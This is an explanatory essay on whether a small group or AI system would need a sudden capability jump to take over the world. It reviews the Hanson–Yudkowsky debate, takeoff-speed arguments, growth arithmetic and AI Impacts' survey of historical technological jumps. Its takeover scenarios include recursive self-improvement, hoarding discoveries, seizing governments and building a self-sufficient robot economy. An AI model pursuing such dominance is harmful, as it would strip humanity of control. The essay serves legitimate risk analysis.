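# Would a small group need a sudden jump in AI capability to dominate the world, and how rare are such jumps?

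## What is the argument, and who made it?

In February 2018, Katja Grace, who works at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked in *Will AI see sudden progress?* whether advanced AI will "let some small group of people or AI systems take over the world". She raised the question because people who study catastrophic risks from AI had argued about it for years and, as she saw it, had rarely changed each other's minds. Some of them answer "probably not". They argue that a small group could dominate the world only if its AI leapt far ahead of everyone else's in one step. They add that technology has seldom advanced by such leaps, and that knowledge passes between human groups fast enough to close most leads that build up slowly.

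The economist Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend), have defended this argument or large parts of it, and so has AI Impacts. On the other side, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI to improve itself abruptly, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how a single project might get far ahead of the others. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the AI Futures Project, has argued that a lead could become decisive without a sudden jump.

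Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the answer affects what people should prepare for. If one project can leap ahead, its builders must have their safety methods ready beforehand, and they alone control what follows. If no project can, people will have warning and time to experiment, but the outcome will depend on ordinary political and economic competition, which no single actor controls.

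In steps, the argument runs:

1. A small group starts with a tiny share of the world's power: its money, researchers, computers and armed force.
2. To dominate, the group must pull far ahead of everyone else combined. From so small a start, that takes a large jump in what its AI can do.
3. Large jumps are rare.
4. What one group learns, others soon learn.

So dominance by a small group is unlikely.

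Premises 3 and 4 cover two ways a group might get ahead. According to premise 3, it is unlikely to do so all at once. If it gets ahead through many small advances instead, then under premise 4 its rivals pick up the early ones while it is still working on the later ones.

Premises 1 and 2 are partly a matter of arithmetic, since a group that grew faster than the world for long enough would also eventually overtake it. Premise 2 faces two further challenges. A modest lead might be enough when everything is moving very fast, and a group might seize existing governments and armies instead of outgrowing them. Premise 3 rests on the record of past technologies and of AI so far, which is weak evidence if something about intelligence makes AI an exception. Premise 4 depends on how well an AI project can keep its secrets.

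### The terms

The phrase *decisive strategic advantage* comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a reading-group guide to the book's chapter on the subject, defines it as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". A project with such an advantage might choose not to use it, and Bostrom asks separately whether it would go on to form a singleton, his term for a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major problems of global coordination. Grace adds that very capable AI need not give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Different parties could control different copies of an AI system, as she says usually happens with new technologies, even if all the copies together could outperform the rest of humanity.

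In the discussion under Grace's guide, a reader proposed the Manhattan Project as an example, arguing that the United States could have used its first atomic bombs to dominate the world. Grace found this plausible but pointed out that the United States was already a large fraction of the world. Any small group inside the project would have had a hard time dominating the world that way. The argument concerns groups far smaller than a great power.

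*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or in which it sharply accelerates economic growth. Writers measure its speed differently. On Bostrom's scale, as AI Impacts reports it, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, while output now doubles about every 25 years. Bostrom might well call the same events moderate. A *slow* (or *soft*) takeoff matters to the argument about dominance because it spreads over years and many actors, so that weaker AI has already changed the world before the strongest arrives.

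A *local* takeoff happens inside one project while the rest of the world stays roughly where it was. In Hanson's sketch of one, reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016), a single AI system and a small supporting team start with resources "tiny on a global scale", find a big innovation in the design of AI software, and apply it to their own system. A fast takeoff need not be local, because the whole world might accelerate at once, but in practice speed and locality are linked. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argue that a slow takeoff makes an outcome with many powers more likely, since the creators of a commercial system would probably license copies of it and competitors would have time to catch up.

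A *jump*, or discontinuity, is an advance that arrives well before the past trend would have produced it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines it as a point substantially above the extended past trend in some measure of performance. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) The size of the jump is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress.

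AI Impacts illustrates this with computer chess. The SSDF, a Swedish association, rates chess programs, and its records show the best rating climbing year by year. In 2007 the best rating jumped above the trend by the equivalent of a bit over five years of progress at the previous pace. That is a fairly modest jump, since the ones AI Impacts describes as rare exceed about ten years of progress in a single advance, on measures that people naturally care about.

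The method requires some judgment in choosing the measure and deciding how to extend the trend. AI Impacts also excludes cases where a quantity first rises from zero, such as the number of scooters of a new brand on its first day of production, because every such case would count as an infinitely large jump.

How much power a group gains from a jump measured in years also depends on how fast the relevant ability was already growing. Ten years of progress would make a group about a third stronger at 3 percent growth a year, but about a thousand times stronger if the ability doubled annually. Premise 3 is about years gained on a trend, while premise 2 is about how many times stronger a group must become, so we can't compare them without knowing the growth rate.

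Fast progress can also be continuous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* tries to separate fast progress from discontinuous progress, which people often confuse. The distinction is hard to apply to a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. AI Impacts concedes that such a loop would not strictly be a jump, since each step would come only a little faster than the last, but argues that if it sped up enough, it would look much like one to anybody living through it.

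### The debate from 2008 to 2019

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects in book form the late-2008 blog exchange that set the terms of the argument. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the book. "Foom" is their word for an AI that rapidly improves its own abilities.

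Hanson opened with an invented company, UberTool, which plans to build a set of tools that help improve one another. It would keep the main improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He then gave a real example that came close. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart never claimed that his team could take over the world, and it did not come close to displacing anybody. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that effective tools need not only a few key insights but also "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He added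 that information now leaks between competitors far more than it did early in the history of life, which keeps winners from getting as far ahead.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's self-improvement loop was too weak to serve as a precedent. Engelbart's tools helped his team invent, but they didn't change the team's brains. An AI that could redesign itself would be improving the system that does the inventing, and Yudkowsky argued that nothing in the history of technology shows how fast that would go. His preferred precedent was the human brain, which did allow humans to take over the world.

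Bostrom's book gave the worry its standard form in 2014. According to Grace's guide, he observed that leading technology projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of their nearest rivals. Whether such a lead matters depends on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff lasts days, a project three months ahead finishes before its nearest rival begins. Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that Bostrom seems to assume a project that, like UberTool, does not share its innovations with the rest of the world.

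Christiano made nearly the whole argument in a short passage he contributed to Grace's guide in October 2014. He wrote that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical edge will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the edge outweighs its smaller size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Anyone who expects AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage must therefore explain "why AI is an unusual technology".

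On 24 February 2018, Grace posed a question to introduce a collection of such explanations. AI Impacts gathered them on its page about jumps and found most of them weak. Christiano (2018) addressed the same subject that day in *Takeoff speeds*. He described the old dispute as one between "a breakthrough within a small group" and a continuous acceleration spread more widely, and he favoured the second. His main reason was that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have built a slightly worse one, which will already have transformed the world. Grace (2020) later addressed the historical half of the case by writing up a survey of jumps in past technologies.

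Kokotajlo answered this argument in August 2019 in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He had several times heard people dismiss a takeover by one project on the grounds that jumps are very rare, that no project could plausibly out-invent "the rest of the world combined", and that trade and theft would spread whatever it found. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's forecast of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over, because a project that hoards its discoveries could keep a lead without out-inventing everyone. He called himself "not super confident" and later reported a flaw in a key step in his argument.

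### How firmly its holders state it

AI Impacts is most confident about premise 3. It calls the base rate of large jumps, meaning how often they have happened across all technologies, "extremely low", and says it has seen no convincing argument for expecting one in AI. It still considers the question open because many people who have thought about it disagree. It is much more tentative about premise 2, saying only that a decisive strategic advantage "arguably" requires a large jump.

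Grace thinks somebody could take over the world without a sudden change in anything, though she considers this less likely, and she put off explaining why. She did not yet find any of the arguments she had collected for a jump compelling. But many people who had studied the question gave local takeoff a substantial probability, and she took this as a sign that she was probably missing something.

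Christiano, often cited as the leading believer in gradual progress, gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten. A later comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently his, puts it at 40 to 50 percent. Those odds refer to his test of economic doublings, not to the chance that a small group will dominate. If the whole world economy grew so quickly that it skipped the four-year doubling, the takeoff would count as fast even if no one project had led it.

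## Why would a small group need a jump and not just steady growth?

Suppose a group holds a share s of the world's total capability, meaning the money, research, computing power and armed force that decide who gets their way. Everyone else holds 1 − s, so the ratio of the group's capability to everyone else's is s/(1 − s). A group with 10 percent of the total, for example, has one ninth as much as the rest of the world combined.

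However fast the world is growing, a small group gains on everyone else only if it grows faster than they do. If the group's capability grows at a continuous rate g and everyone else's at a rate w, the ratio of the group's capability to theirs is multiplied by e^((g − w)t) after t years. Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives a simple example. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same exponential rate, American output will still be eight times as large a century later.

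As an illustration, take a group with 0.1 percent of the world's capability. To match everyone else combined, and so hold half the total, it must raise the ratio from 1/999 to 1, a factor of about 1,000. If it has five years, it must multiply its strength relative to the rest about fourfold every year. If it has fifty years, it needs to gain about 15 percent a year on them. A single thousandfold jump would do it at once. The same calculation for other starting shares gives these figures:

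| Starting share | Factor needed to reach half | Relative growth needed over 5 years | Relative growth needed over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | about 100,000 | ×10 a year | 26% a year |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | ×4 a year | 15% a year |
| 1% | 99 | ×2.5 a year | 10% a year |
| 10% | 9 | ×1.55 a year | 4.5% a year |
| 25% | 3 | ×1.25 a year | 2.2% a year |

These rates come on top of the world's own growth. If everyone else grows at 3 percent a year, the fifty-year group must grow at about 18 percent a year. Half the total is also a modest definition of dominance. To go from half to 99 percent, the group must become about 100 times larger relative to everyone else, which takes a little over three more years at the faster pace and 33 at the slower one.

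Steady growth also gives rivals time to react, which a jump would not. On the five-year path, the group holds about 0.4 percent of the total after one year, 1.6 percent after two, 6 percent after three and 20 percent after four. By then other people have had several years to copy it, refuse to trade with it or unite against it.

Such a jump would equal about ten years of progress if the ability had been doubling every year, but more than 230 years if it had been growing at 3 percent a year.

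### Out-inventing everyone else

Kokotajlo reports an exchange with his opponents, who object that no project could out-invent the rest of the world combined. He answers that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, could. They agree that it could if it were dropped into a world of humans, but reply that in reality everyone else's AI will be improving too, and the world as a whole will improve faster than any one project. They conclude that anyone who expects one project to pull ahead must believe it was already out-innovating the rest of the world before the acceleration began.

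Part of this does follow from arithmetic: a group that starts with less than everyone else and ends with as much must have added more along the way than they did. But it need not add more at the start. In the five-year illustration, if everyone else grows at 3 percent a year, the group adds only about a tenth as much as they do in the first year. Its yearly additions overtake theirs in the third year, and it ends that year with about 6 percent of the total. From the beginning, the group needs only a higher growth rate, so the opponent's last step is too strong. That step would be right if larger economies also grew faster, because the small group would then start with the lower rate.

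The inference also relies on treating discoveries like money, which only the owner can spend. But the hoarding project Kokotajlo describes can use everyone else's public discoveries as well as its own.

### Why a growth gap is hard to keep

Any group must buy most of what it uses. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pointed out that a firm with better software still has to buy its chips from Intel and its power from the electric company. It could build its own chip plant and power station, but matching its suppliers' quality and price would be expensive. And as long as the firm keeps its methods secret, it can't use them to improve the chips it buys or make its electricity cheaper.

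Yudkowsky calculated that if a firm creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own inventing speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5 percent. Suppose, as an illustration, that the firm and the world had both been growing at 3 percent a year. The firm would now grow at 3.015 percent, and would take about 46,000 years to grow a thousandfold relative to the world.

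When a firm trades, its partners get part of any gain. Forethought describes a future in which American companies lead in AI but most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are elsewhere. The companies would earn the most by having their AI instruct workers in, say, German factories, which would then build the new robots in Germany. If several American companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profit. If the United States cut off trade instead, it would have to rediscover the know-how of ASML, the Dutch maker of advanced chip-printing machines.

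A supplier in ASML's position can also bargain. In comments on the forum copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the essay's author suggests that ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leading AI company, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Another commenter, evidently Kokotajlo, thinks the leader would find ways around a refusal. It might buy ASML, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides. He thinks the company could even use trade to end its dependence, by selling profitable products such as drugs and software and spending the income on raw materials and labour to build a robot economy that soon didn't depend on anyone else. Forethought thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still finds the idea "strikingly plausible".

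The more a group can make for itself, the less it depends on outside suppliers. Yudkowsky imagined sending a modern computer back to 1950 and guessed that even the Soviet Union couldn't use it to take over the world, because computing relies on a supply chain of chip factories. The owner of a machine that could build things atom by atom, including copies of itself, might be able to take over if the machine came with a library of designs. But Yudkowsky added that self-sufficiency comes by degrees, since a machine might make 99 percent of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from elsewhere. If several countries were racing to build such machines, the others could be close behind the first to finish.

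Public discoveries don't change the gap between the group and its rivals, since they help both equally. The group's success also attracts imitators, and copying is easier than inventing. Japan and China each grew much faster than the United States for a time because they could adopt existing technology. Copying therefore raises w.

Still, a growth gap can last a long time. Yudkowsky's example was Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, which had earned higher returns than the overall economy for many years. Once its record was long enough to rule out luck, investors could have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in it. They didn't, and Berkshire grew mostly by compounding its own returns. Competitors did not close the gap, but Berkshire also could not use its advantage to attract everyone else's money and grow faster.

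### UberTool

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an invented company, UberTool, that tries to escape these limits by improving itself in private. He started with ordinary tools, saying that one type "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Tools can aid each other in a loop, where A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. If the loop is short and its links are strong, the whole set can improve quickly, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon end, and he counted no more than three in human history that were large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

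UberTool's founders believe they have found the tools for another jump. They plan to spend millions improving the tools again and again, and to sell at most some minor patents until the firm is ready to dominate most industries. The prize is so large that even a very small chance of success might justify a venture capitalist's investment.

Yudkowsky answered that even that probability would be believable only if the firm were doing something on the scale of the first animal brains or human brains. He thought farming, which Hanson counts among the great transitions, was too low a standard. He would also distrust UberTool if its people talked about discounted cash flows and return on investment, because he thought people who really believed in such a plan would not act that way.

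In the derivation's terms, UberTool needs g to stay far above w for years while the firm trades very little. The firm gives up most of the income it could earn from its inventions, as well as the help of outside users who would find faults and suggest improvements. The plan works only if the team's gains from its own tools outweigh both losses.

### Engelbart's team

Engelbart, Hanson's real-world example, had a long head start. He foresaw in some detail what computer tools would look like, and his team built many of them, including a working hypertext publishing system.

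Hanson (2008), in *Friendly Teams*, compared Engelbart's head start with the ones that let farmers displace hunters and industry displace farming. If a lead in a powerful general technology were enough to dominate the world, the rest of the world should have worried about Engelbart. Yet his team displaced almost nothing, and its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software, because he already had the key insights and lacked the many small ones.

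Hanson still held this view eleven years later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he said that big insights usually need many small matching ones before they work, and that this smooths out progress in most fields. He thought the sudden, concentrated scenario was possible but that many people overestimated its likelihood.

One team is weak evidence, though, and Engelbart never carried out the whole UberTool plan. Yudkowsky doubted that Engelbart had tried to capture much of the value he created. The team's failure shows that a head start in tools is not enough, but it is weaker evidence about how a firm would do if it had steady funding and kept its best tools secret.

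### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed even if he had tried to follow UberTool's plan. He thought Engelbart's loop was too weakly recursive, meaning that each improvement did too little to help the team make the next one. He compared it to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Running the compiler on its own code may make it 50 percent faster, but only once, because the extra speed does not make it any better at finding further improvements.

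Engelbart's tools had a similar limit, because they helped only with the visible part of thinking. He was right that cutting and pasting text on a screen beats retyping it. But if he overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing goes into using the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 percent would shrink to 2 percent, because the writer still has to come up with the sentences and arguments. The tools would speed up the invention of better computers just as little.

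Yudkowsky borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. He uses it for the amount of further improvement that each improvement brings. If gains are measured in logarithms, so that successive gains add up, a first gain x leads to a total of x + kx + k²x + ..., which never exceeds x/(1 − k) when k is below 1. The loop then gives its owner a limited boost and stops, but the small group needs to keep growing faster than everyone else. To turn a first gain of 50 percent into a thousandfold one, k would have to be about 0.94.

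His own example falls far short of that. He imagined a team facing a world with a thousand times as many brains. The team makes a private gain of 50 percent, which leads to another 10 percent and then another 1 percent. Together, the three gains make the team about 1.67 times as productive.

But Yudkowsky thought the result would be different if the tool "was itself a mind". Such a tool could take over more and more of the thinking that outsiders now do, so a growing share of all progress would pass through the private loop. Hanson didn't see why only changes to minds should count as recursive. He argued that many past inventions had let people improve things they previously couldn't, and that each had helped everything else grow, but the overall growth rate had very rarely changed. He also doubted Yudkowsky's loose suggestion that modern computer tools had made office workers only 10 percent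 more productive than in 1950. Yudkowsky replied that office workers' output didn't matter here, because only gains that go into making still better tools can compound.

The two men therefore agreed that a small team improving ordinary tools in private will not outgrow the rest of the world, but they disagreed about whether AI would be an ordinary tool.

### What the inference assumes

A small group would need a jump if growth is roughly exponential, power tracks total capability, and the group starts small. Each of these assumptions could be false.

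When growth is roughly exponential, being bigger does not raise anyone's growth rate, so the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same unless something else increases it. If growth were faster than exponential, the growth rate would rise with size, and an early lead would widen without further help. But such growth favours whoever is largest, so a small group would benefit only if it began to accelerate well before the others.

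Some kinds of capability may matter more than others in a conflict, but the calculation treats them all as interchangeable because it assumes that power tracks total capability. Kokotajlo observes that small, technologically advanced nations have regularly beaten huge empires and coalitions, so a group with the right 1 percent of the world's capability might overpower much of the rest. A group could also gain power without growing by seizing a government or an army.

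A lead in one field may bring less power than it seems to. Yudkowsky considered a group that builds self-replicating machines a week before its rivals. The group would still have to design weapons or surveillance tools for the machines to make before it could govern anyone, and a week might not be nearly long enough.

The assumption that the group starts small fits a company or a laboratory better than a great power. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States from about a quarter of world output to about 70 percent. If a group that began with 0.1 percent multiplied the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's by eight, it would hold only about 0.8 percent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they don't need to catch up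 with the rest of the world.

A group's size also depends on what one counts. An AI company may employ a tiny fraction of the world's workers but own a much larger fraction of the computers that can run advanced AI. The company's share of workers may be the better guide to its strength while people do most of the world's work, but its share of computers matters more if AI comes to do most of it. In a made-up example, a company has 0.001 percent of the workers and 10 percent of the computers. To match the rest of the world combined, it would have to become about 100,000 times stronger if strength is measured by workers, but only 9 times stronger if it is measured by computers.

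## How often has technology advanced in large jumps?

Most of the evidence for premise 3 comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies that its researchers kept extending until April 2020. Its main authors were Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Kokotajlo, who also argues that a lead could become decisive without a jump. They wanted a base rate for judging how likely a jump in AI is.

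### Finding and measuring the jumps

The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced in a large jump. They asked on Facebook and Quora, asked people they knew, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises (AI Impacts, 2019). They also offered rewards of $50 to $500 for strong examples (Hsu, 2015, *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*). About fifty of the suggestions remained unexamined or only partly examined.

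For each technology they investigated, the researchers had to choose what to measure. A better cotton gin, for example, might let one worker clean more cotton in a day without making cleaned cotton much cheaper. They preferred measures for which they could find historical figures.

They then worked out the trend before each new record. They usually treated progress as either linear, with the same amount gained each year, or exponential, with the same percentage gained each year. They used the average rate between the first and last records of the period rather than fitting a line through all the points. As they moved forward in time, they might decide after several years of unusually fast progress that a new trend had begun, and later records would then have to beat the faster pace to count as jumps.

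They subtracted the time since the last record from the size of each jump, measured in years. By this measure, a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes up the lost ground all at once has not jumped.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. A researcher also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning it clearly broke with an established trend. If there are only a few scattered records, a point may be far above the trend line only because the line was a poor guess.

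### One case with its figures

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a threshold temperature. The first known superconductor, mercury, had a threshold of about 4.15 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in the project's data. By 1986 the record was 35 kelvin. In 1987 a ceramic with the formula YBa2Cu3O7 raised it to 93.

1. From 1911 to 1986 the record rose by about 31 kelvin in 75 years, or 0.41 kelvin a year.
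2. The new ceramic added 58 kelvin.
3. At 0.41 kelvin a year, 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years.
4. One year had passed since the previous record, which leaves a jump of 140 years.

That makes it a large jump, and the researchers judged it robust. But that result assumes a linear trend. If the record had been growing exponentially, by about 2.9 percent a year, the step from 35 to 93 kelvin would equal about 33 years of progress, which is a moderate jump. The researchers gave this exponential trend a weight of 35 percent in their spreadsheet.

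Physicists had reason to be surprised, because they understood the leading theory to rule out superconductivity above roughly 30 kelvin (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at temperatures up to about that limit. This was not far above the trend, but the ceramic belonged to a new class of materials, and within a year researchers found another ceramic with a much higher threshold temperature. By 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

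### What the totals count

AI Impacts studied 21 areas of technology and measured 38 trends in them. In 20 of the trends it found at least one jump equal to ten or more years' worth of progress, and in 15 it found at least one equal to a hundred or more. Many trends had several jumps, so there were 88 in all, 39 of them large.

There are fewer events than jumps, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. Grace counts 63 events, of which ten caused large robust jumps, five caused moderate robust jumps, and 48 caused jumps that did not stand out clearly from their trends. The ten events account for 14 large robust jumps, because an Egyptian pyramid caused jumps in three trends of building height, and one ship and one aeroplane flight each caused jumps in two trends. Those 14 jumps fall in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 percent.

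Earlier totals were lower. When Hsu wrote about the project in 2015, it listed only two large jumps, nuclear weapons and superconductors. A later edition of the survey listed 68 jumps in 17 trends. The researchers had kept adding cases, and in 2019 they tried to apply the same method to all of them, which revealed many jumps that nobody would notice by looking at a graph.

The order of events affects how much we can rely on premise 3. AI Impacts called jumps rare when it had verified around five examples and was still looking for more. By April 2020, Grace thought that jumps, including large ones, were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common". She had earlier taken the shortage of good examples as a sign that few existed, but the researchers later found many in places where they had not particularly been looking.

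### The ten large jumps

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress | Multiple of the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | about 8,500 | 4.8 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | 5 to 6 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | about 2,100 | 32 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | about 1,300 | 78 |
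| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | about 230 | 2.5 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | about 350 | 4 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | about 130 | 1.9 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 | 2,400 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 | 35 |
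| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 | 2.7 |

The last two columns are very different. The George Washington Bridge was more than a century ahead of its trend, but its span was less than twice the previous record. Only nuclear weapons brought the thousandfold increase that a group with 0.1 percent of the world's capability would need, and that increase was in the energy per kilogram of explosive, which is only one ingredient of military strength.

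**Nuclear weapons.** Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that in 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. Five years later, the best explosive was 4,500 times as effective. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than three thousand under other assumptions about the trend.

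The number is so large partly because chemical explosives had improved so slowly. Their energy per weight rose less than fourfold in the over 1,100 years between early gunpowder and the best explosive of 1942, or about 0.1 percent a year. If energy per weight had been doubling every year, the same jump would have equaled only about eleven years of progress.

AI Impacts attributes the jump to physics. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and engineers had no intermediate options to develop. AI Impacts does not think the chain reaction, in which each split atom sets off others, was directly responsible, though this is a common explanation. Money also mattered, since the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, which Grace presumes was a sharp increase over earlier spending on explosives.

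The idea of nuclear weapons also came late. A few years before the first bombs, even physicists generally did not think they were possible, according to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*. The United States started building them almost as soon as it realised it could. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that by the time people discovered the bomb, it was already worth building. If they had understood it decades earlier, they might have spent some of those decades on smaller projects.

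Early nuclear weapons, however, were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives per unit of explosive power. AI Impacts estimates that building one more early atomic bomb cost $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while a ton of TNT itself cost about $10,400. Including the cost of the Manhattan Project raises the figure for atomic bombs to about $111,000. The comparison is rough, and it understates the cost of conventional bombs because it counts only their explosive. AI Impacts suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements there and usually find many small ones.

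Cost per ton leaves out how much easier it is to deliver one bomb than thousands. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano calculated that the atomic bombs of the Second World War cost about as much per death as firebombing, even including development costs. He thought they were about ten times cheaper by 1950, when the United States had more than a hundred. He guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would have given a decisive strategic advantage, but a two-year lead would not.

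Several commenters doubted this. The United States had the bomb for about four years before the Soviet Union tested one. But as late as 1948 it had fewer than a hundred, and would have had to deliver them in slow bombers that the new jet fighters could shoot down. One commenter pointed out that four years' progress in tanks, fighters or code-breaking would also have decided the war. So people disagree about how much usable power even the largest jump in the survey provided.

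For centuries, ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic. Then in 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across without stopping in a modified bomber, about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Aeroplanes had already been getting faster, but until then none could fly far enough. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, with a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. The jump in 1919 was larger because sixteen years of gradual gains in aeroplane speed entered the Atlantic record at once.

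Missiles also beat the aeroplane speed record by a wide margin in 1957. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to be moving extremely fast to reach another continent. By Grace's rough calculation, it needs about 7,000 knots for the shortest Atlantic crossing. No aeroplane had come near that speed, so any missile that could make the crossing was bound to beat the record by a wide margin. Grace thinks an observer who followed the speed of rockets could plausibly have predicted the jump. A leader who gets ahead this way may therefore not take its rivals by surprise.

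**The telegraph.** Before the first working transatlantic cable in 1858, news crossed the ocean by ship, which took more than a week. People already used the telegraph on land, but laying a cable under an ocean was much harder. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so a ship would have been quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words. It failed after about a month, and its backers took eight years to get another cable working, mostly because they could not find support. Cyrus Field led all five attempts, put in his own money and formed new companies when the old ones failed. Grace thinks Field may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years.

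**The *Great Eastern*.** Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. As far as Grace can tell, it existed because Brunel thought it would be a good idea. It never filled its holds and lost money for years, until its owners sold it and the buyers used it to lay the second Atlantic cable. The size of its jump, 400 years of progress, also depends heavily on which trend it is measured against. Royal Navy warships had been growing ever faster, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. AI Impacts says many records for ships and buildings came about mainly because somebody had the means and the desire to build something big.

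The researchers also scored each jump from 0 to 5 for how much it resulted from a fundamentally new approach. Nuclear weapons and the first telegraph cable got 5, the flight and the missile got 4, and the other six got 2 or less. Large jumps on some measure can therefore happen without a fundamentally new approach, but the jumps without one include a bridge, a pyramid and an unprofitable ship.

Their spreadsheet has columns for how much each jump changed the world and whether one faction took over the sector as a result. The researchers seem to have left those columns blank, so they did not count how often a jump led to dominance, which is what the argument is about. In the individual histories, no small private group came to dominate much of anything in any of the ten cases. The *Great Eastern* lost money, and the first cable soon broke. The Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away,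 was only accurate enough to hit a city, and Germany lost the war that year.

### Why jumps can be rare when over half the trends have one

AI Impacts chose its trends by asking for examples of abrupt progress and dropping the unpromising ones, so finding jumps in 20 of 38 trends is weak evidence about technology in general. It says its results can serve at most as "a loose upper bound" on how often similar trends jump. It adds that it may have missed jumps in some trends because it studied them only for short periods.

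Some of the trends also cover very long periods. The data on building heights start in 10,000 BC, and even a very rare event is likely to happen at some point in twelve thousand years. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year, or one per trend every thousand years. At that rate, a given trend has about a 1 percent chance of such a jump in any decade.

When a trend is slow, a very small improvement can count as a jump of many years. Beauvais Cathedral reached 153 metres in 1569, about two metres more than the tallest structure then standing. Because heights had risen by only about a centimetre a year since 10,000 BC, those two metres count as a jump of 138 years. The researchers did not judge this jump robust, and it is one of the 48 unclear events.

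Jumps look less negligible when measured by their share of progress. In the survey's average trend, about 14 percent of all progress came in large robust jumps. Grace treats this as the chance that a technology reaches any given level of performance in such a jump. The argument about dominance concerns takeoff, whenever that happens, so this figure is closer to what we need than the yearly rate of 0.1 percent, which is suited to asking whether AI will jump in a particular year. Like the yearly rate, the 14 percent comes from trends chosen because they looked likely to jump, so the figure for ordinary trends is probably lower.

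### Sempere's wider list

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for advancing abruptly. The list includes aviation, nuclear technology, condoms, furniture and roller coasters. After reading briefly about each technology, he judged that 19 had plausibly jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24 percent of the 50 technologies.

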